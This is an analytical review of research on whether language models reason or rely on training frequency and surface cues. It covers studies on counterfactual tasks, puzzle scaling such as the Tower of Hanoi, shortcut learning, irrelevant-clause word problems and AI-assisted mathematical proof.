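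OpenAI didn't show users o1's reasoning, but it reported the number of tokens in it. On all four tasks that compared likely with unlikely answers, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. Five tasks were tested in a common and a rare version. On two of them, ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens for the rare version, even though it was about equally accurate on both. On the other three, the number of tokens was nearly the same.

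The extra tokens are good evidence against the absence reading, that models have no deliberative process. The simplest explanation is that the rare versions were harder for o1 and it compensated by reasoning more. The trigger reading, that models can deliberate but often don't start, explains the near-equal scores well but not the 47% on improbable sentences, since o1 reasons before every answer. That figure fits the training-bound reading better. As McCoy and colleagues point out, o1 also writes its reasoning one token at a time, so the same preference for probable text may affect each step. It may also affect how o1 chooses between several lines of reasoning. Differences in training may also explain some of o1's lead over GPT-4.

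*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested models on shift ciphers with several shifts. In one example, GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It correctly explained that each letter moves back three places, then went straight to the answer, "ranker zlmqwe", instead of the correct "rakibo zlmqwe". It had turned the first meaningless word into a real one and decoded the second perfectly. In another example, GPT-4o wrote out every letter of a message with a shift of 6 and got the whole message right, even though 6 is a much rarer shift than 3. Two examples prove little, but describing the method evidently didn't stop GPT-4o from giving a more probable answer, while working through each letter may have helped it avoid one.

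### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) studied the frequency of tasks by changing a usual assumption in each of 11 familiar kinds of task. In one, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the highest digit is 8 and you carry at nine instead of ten. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, because the last digits add up to twelve, which is one nine and three ones.

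When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. In another task, it correctly predicted what short Python programs would do 73.5% of the time under the normal rules, and 24.8% of the time when the prompt said that list items are numbered from 1 instead of 0.

A model might fail such a test because it misunderstood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked much easier questions that depended on the rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 answered 90% of those correctly, so it mostly understood base 9 but couldn't reliably add in it.

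How common a number base is seems to affect GPT-4's accuracy more than how close it is to base 10. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, compared with 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, but programmers use bases 8 and 16 far more. Still, GPT-4 had not mastered base 16 in general. With four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell to 9% in base 16 but was still 83% in base 10.

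Telling GPT-4 to reason in steps didn't always help. In base 8, it scored 82% without that instruction and 22 points lower with it. Worked examples helped more. After 16 of them, GPT-4 got 88.4% right in base 9 and nearly everything right in base 8, so a longer prompt could close a large part of the gap in base 9.

Wu and colleagues admit that they couldn't always keep the difficulty equal. One of their tasks was to name a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. A lower score could come from the extra step rather than the rarity of the key.

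### Do people also get worse?

Changed rules may make a task harder for anyone. Wu and colleagues suspected that people would also do worse with little time but could adapt given enough time, though their study had no human participants. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and GPT models the same altered puzzles.

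One kind of puzzle was a three-by-three grid of digits that follow a pattern. The solver has to supply a missing entry, normally the one at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell either moved the gap to a random position or replaced the digits with other symbols.

| | Normal puzzle | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

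GPT-4 did better than people on the normal puzzles but fell far behind them when the gap moved. It could correctly say where the gap was in all nine positions, so it hadn't simply misread the grid. It also had no trouble with symbols, although a grid of symbols is surely rarer in web text than a grid of digits, so rarity alone doesn't explain the contrast. A likelier reason is that a gap at the bottom right comes at the end of the text, so the model can fill it by continuing the text, which is what developers train models to do.

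In a second kind of puzzle, the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Lewis and Mitchell reordered some letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a made-up sequence of symbols, and told the solver the new order. Over all versions of the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% and GPT-4 averaged 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did worse with the altered ones. On the hardest puzzles, people averaged only 26% and GPT-4 20%, and changing the alphabet made little difference to either.

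Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu originally reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on many such puzzles. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to two earlier critiques that also used altered alphabets. Their paper, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, presents evidence that language models can solve the altered versions too. Both sides may be right, since a model can solve many altered puzzles and still do worse on them than on the originals.

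The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because Lewis and Mitchell told GPT-4 to give only its answer to the grid puzzles, while people could think for as long as they liked. They didn't test step-by-step prompts or reasoning models, so people may have done better because they deliberated, because their accuracy depends less on how common a task is, or both.

### What models take from their training text

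If accuracy depends on how common something was in training, a model might need to have seen the answer itself often, or only the method. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) could investigate this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* because several of them worked at Cohere, which trains its own models, and so had access to the training text.

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how much more or less probable a model's answer would become if a document counted for slightly more in training. Measuring a document's influence directly would mean removing it, training the model again and seeing how its answers change, which would take too much computation to repeat for millions of documents. They applied the method to 5 million documents and two Cohere models, with 80 questions per model. Half of the questions asked for facts, such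 as the height of the tallest mountain, and half were simple mathematics problems.

For each question, they then looked at the 500 most influential documents. These contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The documents almost never contained the answer to a mathematics problem, even when it appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents, but a document that influenced one problem about the slope of a line usually influenced other slope problems in a similar way. The most influential documents for the slope problems often explained the method or contained code for it.

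So the models solved the mathematics problems by applying a method learned from many texts to new numbers, rather than by looking up the answers. For reasoning, then, how often the method appeared in training should matter most. This also helps explain why GPT-4 could do ordinary sums it had never seen but struggled in base 9, where few texts show how to carry.

Ruis and colleagues sampled only a small part of the training text and chose kinds of problems that the models already solved at least 80% of the time. Their results therefore describe what happens when reasoning works, but don't show where a model's errors come from or whether a method it learned for one kind of problem helps with another.

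### Rare programming languages in 2026

Two programming studies test the effect of task frequency on newer models. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The models were then asked for the same programs in five obscure languages invented as jokes or curiosities. One, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and in another, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. The models had the documentation for each language, and in some trials they could correct their programs up to five times after seeing the results. The best score in any of the obscure languages was 11.2%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

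These languages are rare. On the code-sharing site GitHub, about 685,000 projects are labeled Python, 2,028 are labeled Brainfuck and 11 are labeled Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. But the inventors of the rare languages also made them hard to use on purpose, so rarity alone can't explain the low scores. Rarity also predicts scores poorly among the five languages. Brainfuck has over 20 times as many projects as Befunge-98, yet GPT-5.4's best score was 6.2% in Brainfuck and 11.2% in Befunge-98.

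Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) tested the same model, GPT-5.4, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They let it work through the 80 problems in order, keep its files from one problem to the next and test its programs without limit. It averaged 99.7% over four of the languages. In Whitespace, it solved all 80 problems after previously solving none.

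In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing the rare language directly. On one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a generator in Python, and the resulting 24,500-character Brainfuck program passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. GPT-5.4 did as well with generators in Rust, another widely used language, as with generators in Python.

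The models thus turned a rare task into a common one. They still did far worse when they had to write the rare language themselves, which supports the frequency explanation. But getting around the problem also took deliberation. After its first attempt failed, Opus 4.6 decided to use a generator without being told to, and tested the result.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to teach the strategy to three weaker models. A written description made almost no difference. They then added a small library of Python code for building generators, which contained no solved problems. With the library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, the same as Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model tested, went only from 4 to 7.

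## Does step-by-step reasoning hold up beyond the problems a model was trained on?

Claude Opus 4.6 got around its weakness in Brainfuck by writing Python, which it was good at. A problem that a model can't solve with a familiar method is a harder test of deliberation. Outsiders can't set up this test cleanly for commercial models because they don't know what those models were trained on, so some researchers train their own.

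### Models that know only two operations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on strings of letters, using two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes down the intermediate string before it answers. For example, replacing the letters of APPLE gives NCCYR, and then moving the first letter to the end gives CCYRN.

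The models got both the working and the answer right 100% of the time on combinations they had practised. In another test, they practised replacing twice, replacing then moving, and moving then replacing, but then had to move twice. Their working was correct every time, but only 0.01% of their final answers were right. When the test included an operation the models had never seen, they got nothing right.

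In another test, models trained only on replacing then moving had to move first and then replace. They always gave the right answer but with the wrong working. They had apparently written out the steps in the order they were trained on, which gives the same result. Moving the first letter of APPLE gives PPLEA, and then replacing the letters gives CCYRN, the same as replacing first and then moving.

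Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, adding or dropping letters to reach four. Models trained only on problems with a fixed number of steps failed when that number changed. Accuracy fell when Zhao and colleagues inserted, deleted or changed a symbol in the question. Some of that drop isn't brittleness, because deleting a letter from the string changes the problem.

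They also derive a limit on how badly a model can do on new problems:

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks with more training examples

B is the largest possible loss on one problem, and Δ measures how different the test problems are from the training problems, from 0 for the same mix to 1 for no overlap. The formula guarantees good results on similar problems without predicting bad results on different ones. With no overlap, the limit is at least 2B, which rules nothing out because no loss can exceed B. So only the experiments support the claim that step-by-step reasoning is a "mirage".

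Bigger models did no better, with much the same pattern from 62,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 3 billion. The pattern also held when the researchers further trained two finished models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter problems. But the other models differed from a commercial one mainly in how little variety their training included, rather than in size. Training on only three combinations of two operations gives a model little basis for learning that operations can be combined freely. Llama and Qwen had been trained on far more varied material, but intensive training on a narrow set of problems can teach a model to reproduce that set and little else.

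The models also quickly learned the missing combination with extra training in which about 15 in every 100,000 examples showed it. Zhao and colleagues see this as more evidence that models depend on patterns in their training data. It also suggests that the models were close to combining the operations. The experiments are good evidence that writing out steps is not enough to make a method general, but they can't show what much broader training would do.

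### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested already trained reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3, usually with 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

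The results depended on the size of the puzzle. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but they began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though they were well below their output limit. This drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Giving the models a method for solving the puzzle didn't help on the Tower of Hanoi or on a puzzle in which red and blue checkers swap sides.

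Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. His clearest objection concerns the River Crossing puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution, but the models still got zero for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from a revised version and pointed out that most of the failures begin at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

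Lawsen also argued that the answers to the larger Hanoi puzzles were too long for the models to write. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short on purpose, and one model did write that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list of moves, so it doesn't explain why the first illegal move with eight disks typically came around move 40 of 255.

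Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. They had evidently learned the method. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so writing it takes little deliberation.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran both puzzles with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the length problem, the researchers had it solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, but it still ran into trouble at around eight disks. It could solve River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The puzzle is easy with a boat that size, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back without anyone being separated from their agent. Success there is weak evidence that a model can handle the harder versions.

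### How small errors add up

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves the whole puzzle with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
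| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

If a model's accuracy per move stays the same, each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly squares its probability of success, because it doubles the number of moves. R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it should solve about 3% with nine disks and could easily solve none in 25 attempts. Shojaee and colleagues report that it collapsed at nine, which fits this well. A model's success rate can therefore fall suddenly to zero even if it is no worse at any single move.

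Independent errors don't fully explain the failures. If a model made a mistake about once in 40 moves, as the typical first error with eight disks suggests, it would solve only about 46% of five-disk puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. Its first error also came around move 100 with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. Accuracy per move must therefore depend on the size of the puzzle. Perhaps larger stacks are harder to keep track of, or Claude had memorized the solutions to small puzzles. Researchers can investigate this by having models write down where every disk is after each move, as *LEAD* (2026) does, to distinguish a wrong choice of move from a wrong record of the disks.

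Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance by having R1 always pick the most probable token. R1 still collapsed, so unlucky picks weren't the cause, but a model can also make mistakes without any randomness. The collapse may not mark a fixed limit, either. In the same test, on a block-stacking puzzle, R1 collapsed at four blocks when it always picked the most probable token, but not until 30 when it picked partly at random.

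A collapse in accuracy is better evidence that a model fails to catch its mistakes than that it can't carry out dependent steps, since a model that gets 40 moves right in a row has carried out many. The table assumes that no mistake is ever corrected, but every illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to spot by comparing two disks. If a model caught and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, its accuracy per move would rise from 99.9% to 99.99%, and its success rate with 10 disks would rise from 36% to 90%.

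*BeyondBench* (2025) describes how a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempted the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. The model made an illegal move at move 23 but continued until move 63, when its output stated that all the disks had arrived. A six-disk puzzle takes 63 moves, though the match may be a coincidence.

River Crossing is stronger evidence of a problem with reasoning. A model with 99% accuracy per crossing would get all 11 right about 90% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong by about the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so models have seldom been trained on their solutions. If so, the failure supports the frequency explanation, or the version of the deliberation hypothesis in which models deliberate only in patterns learned from training.

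### Languages made up at random

River Crossing is at least a known type of puzzle. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) instead generated problems at random and made them as simple as they could.

The first task can be pictured as a house with three rooms, each painted red or green. In every room, the letters a, b and c each lead to a particular room, which may be the same one. The researchers chose the colours and where each letter leads at random. Someone walks through the house following a string of 30 letters and notes the colour after each, and the model must predict the last colour from the first 29. In a second task, models saw 30 strings that all end in a room of the right colour and had to complete a new one.

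The models were compared with programs that only count. A 6-gram program takes the last five symbols, looks for the same five earlier in the text, and copies the symbol that usually came next. If it finds no match, it tries a shorter stretch. A program that tries every possible house provided an upper limit.

| | Predicting the last colour | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every house | 96.4% | 100% |
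| 6-gram program | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| 4-gram program | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| Best language model | 88.7% (Qwen2.5-7B) | 82.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5, told how the strings arise | 96.7% | 87.5% |
| Simplest guess | 68.9% | 53.3% |

Every language model tested performed worse than the 4-gram program on both tasks. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language.

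The second-to-last row, for GPT-5 with an explanation, shows that this conclusion is too strong. When told that the strings came from a system with three states, GPT-5 predicted colours as well as the program that tries every house. It could therefore do the reasoning, but it didn't identify the kind of problem without the explanation. Claude Opus 5 had the same difficulty with the hidden-rule puzzles in Witness, where stating the rules raised its score to almost full marks. The explanation helped GPT-5 less with completing strings, and GPT-5 still scored below the 4-gram program on that task.

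Asking models to write out their steps often made their predictions less accurate. GPT-4o predicted 83.7% of the colours correctly when it answered at once and 67.8% when it reasoned first. Gupta and colleagues also read 60 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations for a house that adds up numbers and checks whether the total is divisible by three. Claude relied on local rules, such as "the letter a changes nothing", and never recognised that the house was adding up numbers. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, which the researchers tested on only 30 houses, so we can't tell from the results how the models of late 2026 would do.

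### Failing the easiest puzzle

The models in all these experiments may have failed because the new problems were harder, but Aatish Bhatia found a model that failed on easier ones. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (2026), he trained a small GPT on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards. But on a board one move away from being solved, it made a few wrong moves and then an impossible one. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

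Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so probably no training example started that close. The model's accuracy tracked how common a type of board was in training, not how many steps it took to solve. Neither the fixed number of layers nor accumulated errors can explain a failure on a puzzle that takes one move.

These boards were in a sense already in the training data, because every training solution reaches a board one move from solved just before it ends. The model had learned to make the last move at the end of a long solution, but not when it started from the same position.

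Bhatia's model writes only moves, so its output has no room for checking whether the board is already in order. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), by Yang, Li and colleagues, tests models that do write out intermediate steps and finds a similar dependence on the surrounding text. The models had to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit after each operation. For add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7.

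The researchers trained the same six-layer network in two ways. An ordinary chain-of-thought model saw all its earlier working at every step. A recursive model started a fresh page for each part, such as double(2), and passed only the result back. Both were nearly perfect on working as long as in training, up to 595 tokens. On longer working they differed sharply:

| Length of the working compared with the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive model |
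|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

By the end, the chain-of-thought model did about as well as random guessing of a digit. It had written out every step it needed, so missing steps didn't cause the failure. Yang and colleagues suspected that the model relied on shortcuts in the earlier working, so they planted some in the training data to test this. In one training set, a value deep inside the working always equalled the final answer. In another, the answer depended on whether its position in the text was even or odd. They then broke these links and tested the models again.

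The chain-of-thought model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0% in the test with the copied value, and 92.7% of its answers matched the planted shortcut. In the test with the position, its accuracy fell to 9.7%, and 90.3% of its answers matched the shortcut. The recursive model, which had no access to the shortcuts, scored 87.3% and 99.7% on the two tests, respectively. Across all six kinds of planted shortcut, the chain-of-thought model never scored above 15% once the shortcut no longer predicted the correct answer.

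Planting a shortcut guarantees that a wrong rule fits the training data, so these tests don't show how often models learn such rules from ordinary text. But the length test had no planted shortcut, and hiding the earlier working helped just as much there. The researchers also taught the recursive model where each part begins and ends, which a model would have to work out itself on an unfamiliar problem. Some commercial systems already pass parts of a task to a copy of the model with a fresh context.

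### Can one define reasoning by the complexity of solutions?

These experiments are hard to compare because they change different things. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common measure. Under its definition, a model can reason about a kind of task if it still does well when the simplest solution is more complex than any solution in its training data. For instance, a model that has learned to read the Roman numerals IV and XX should also be able to read LXXXIX (89), which takes more steps.

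Their measure differs from length, because a short logic puzzle can be harder to process than a long row of identical letters. It also differs from the ability to combine familiar operations in new ways, which Zhao and colleagues tested, because a new pair of operations may take no more steps than the old pairs.

The definition does not specify how to measure a solution's complexity. Samiei and colleagues allow both the number of steps in a solution and the length of the shortest program that produces it. In the Tower of Hanoi, fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, but the program is hardly longer than for three disks. Apple's models therefore failed to generalise if we count moves, but the models that wrote Lawsen's program had little generalising to do if we count program length. The definition also does not cover Bhatia's result, since his model failed on boards with simpler solutions than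 those it was trained on. Applying the definition to a commercial model would require knowing the most complex solution in its training data.

### The mathematics of 2026

Language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, which suggests that step-by-step reasoning also works on problems unlike those in the training data. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts Apple's critique with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026.

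In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a much bigger result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also confirms a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

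One reading is that the model's reasoning went beyond its sources. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude can't have recited a proof from its training text. It must have combined steps in a new way, in a proof that takes tens of thousands of lines of Lean even in its shorter version. The small models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments couldn't even combine two familiar operations in a way they hadn't practised. The proof is therefore strong evidence against calling the best models' reasoning a "mirage" too.

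On the other reading, the proof comes from heavy training in a field where answers can be checked. In reinforcement learning, a program like Lean can grade any number of proofs without a person and almost without error. A model can therefore practise on an enormous number of proofs, until it is thoroughly familiar with the usual moves, such as trying a special case or giving up on a lemma that doesn't work. It then proves a new theorem with methods it has already practised. This would also explain why the best models can advance mathematics and still miss some elementary questions, which nobody thought to train them on.

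A checker also helps while the model is working. If a model wrote a 76,000-line proof without one, and each line had a 99.99% chance of being right, the whole proof would be right only about once in 2,000 attempts. With Lean, a model can find and correct each mistake before going on. The proof therefore doesn't show that a model can reliably monitor its own work over such lengths, because Lean can do much of the checking. Claude also had help from a person. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

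The two readings are largely compatible. A model may have learned its way of working from checkable problems and then used it to reach results far from anything in its training data. The readings differ on what to expect in fields such as history or law, where no program can check whether an argument is good. If the model's reasoning is general, it should also produce new ideas in those fields, but if it depends on practice with a checker, progress there should be much slower.

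## When does a model answer from surface cues instead of the question asked?

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, although the car has to be there. Surface cues can explain the mistake, because people often ask whether a place is near enough to walk to, and a short distance usually goes with the answer "walk", whatever the trip is for. The question is short and its words are ordinary, so neither rare wording nor a long chain of steps can explain it.

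### What a shortcut is

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern, but did no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other positions.

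At least three rules fitted the training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the pictures showed which rule the network's makers wanted, and testing the network on more pictures of the same kind wouldn't have revealed which one it had learned.

In symbols, let Y be the right answer, C the feature that makes it right, and S a cue that happens to accompany C. In training, the cue predicts the answer about as well as the real feature does:

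P_train(Y | S) ≈ P_train(Y | C) ≈ 1

At test, the link between S and Y breaks, but C still determines Y:

P_test(Y | S) ≪ 1, while P_test(Y | C) ≈ 1

In the star and moon pictures, C is the shape and S is the position. Geirhos and colleagues added the position cue on purpose, as Yang and colleagues did with other cues in their study of recursive models. Ordinary data often contain such cues by accident.

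In an early language study, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) examined models that judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models only checked whether every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. In a standard training set, this rule gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so it is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could handle those by using the word "not" as a second cue.

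The HANS test set checks whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. In many of its pairs, the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a Google model that classifies text in a single pass, was nearly always right when the second sentence did follow. When the second sentence simply swapped the subject and object of the first, BERT scored 0%. Guessing would have scored around 50%, so this is strong evidence that BERT relied on the shared words. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced the problem.

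The HANS sentences are short and use common words, so a familiar-looking prompt can trigger a shortcut. A rare prompt doesn't necessarily mislead a model: GPT-4 solved grids of symbols about as well as grids of digits. Improbable answers and surface cues also lead to different mistakes. When the right answer is just improbable, a model tends to produce more probable text, as GPT-4 did when it decoded "chanted" as "changed". When a cue causes the mistake, the model gives the answer the cue suggests, even if that answer is no more common than the right one.

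### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, looked for this kind of mistake in arithmetic. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Each question came after eight worked examples, and the models had to reason step by step. Most models scored lower on the new versions, though often only slightly. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, went from 87% to 79.1%, and GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%.

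They then added a clause that has no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so he has

44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The table compares this change with adding a clause the solver does need, such as a further price drop in a problem about the cost of a phone call.

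| Model | New names and numbers | Useful clause added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 63.4% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 80.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 93.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 94.3% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 95.4% | 77.4% |

Adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowered the three OpenAI models' scores by between 15 and 32 points. Adding a useful clause hardly affected them, even though it makes a problem longer and usually harder, so length and extra work can't explain the drop. The probability of the answer can't explain it either, since the wrong answer, 185, is no likelier a number than the correct one, 190. But the subtraction is familiar, because in school problems a phrase like "but five of them" usually means that the solver has to take five away. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from similar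 training examples.

Some of the problems are less clear than the one about kiwis. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and got $39. A person might wonder why the problem mentions the donation.

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that current models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning. The results with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested 20 open models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found a statistically significant change in only 8. They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. But larger numbers can't explain the effect of the irrelevant clause, because the problems with and without it come from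 the same templates.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, investigated what the irrelevant clause does inside a model. The original problems were never released, so they wrote their own and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. They found that the model's layers first strip away the story, then plan which operations to carry out, then fill in the numbers, and finally calculate the result. The clause about small kiwis would disrupt the planning stage, roughly between layers 22 and 36.

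Qu and Gomes traced the failures to a small set of attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention mechanism. Some of these heads pushed the model towards the wrong plan, and others pushed against it. Strengthening the second group corrected about half of the failures without retraining. So Llama has an orderly way of solving these problems, and the clause disrupts one stage of it, which is a narrower fault than an inability to reason.

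Newer models still lose accuracy on similar problems, at least in Bangla. In *DAGGER* (2026), irrelevant clauses lowered the scores of reasoning models by 14 to 20 points and those of ordinary models by up to 41. *BanglaMATH* (2025) reports a drop of about 20% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 when two irrelevant details were added, but that test used only 60 problems. Models have less training text in Bangla than in English, so they may well do better in English.

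### Facts that nobody states

School problems usually state every fact the solver needs, but the car wash question leaves out the most important one. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions with traps of this and other kinds, in 20 categories. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another asks whether to google a fix for a broken internet connection or call the provider.

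Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking did best, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The eight models averaged 40% on questions in which the car or boat has to come along, which were among the hardest, and GPT-4o got none of them right. The easiest category was rapid growth, at 95%. Tang attributes that high score to famous puzzles such as the one about the lilies. A model that answers a famous trick question correctly may therefore still get one wrong that works the same way in a less familiar setting.

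BrainBench has no formal human baseline, so the claim that anyone could answer its questions is an assumption. Tang reports ten attempts per question but only 300 answers per model. With 100 questions, that is three attempts each, which also fits the category scores. Each category score is therefore based on 15 answers rather than 50.

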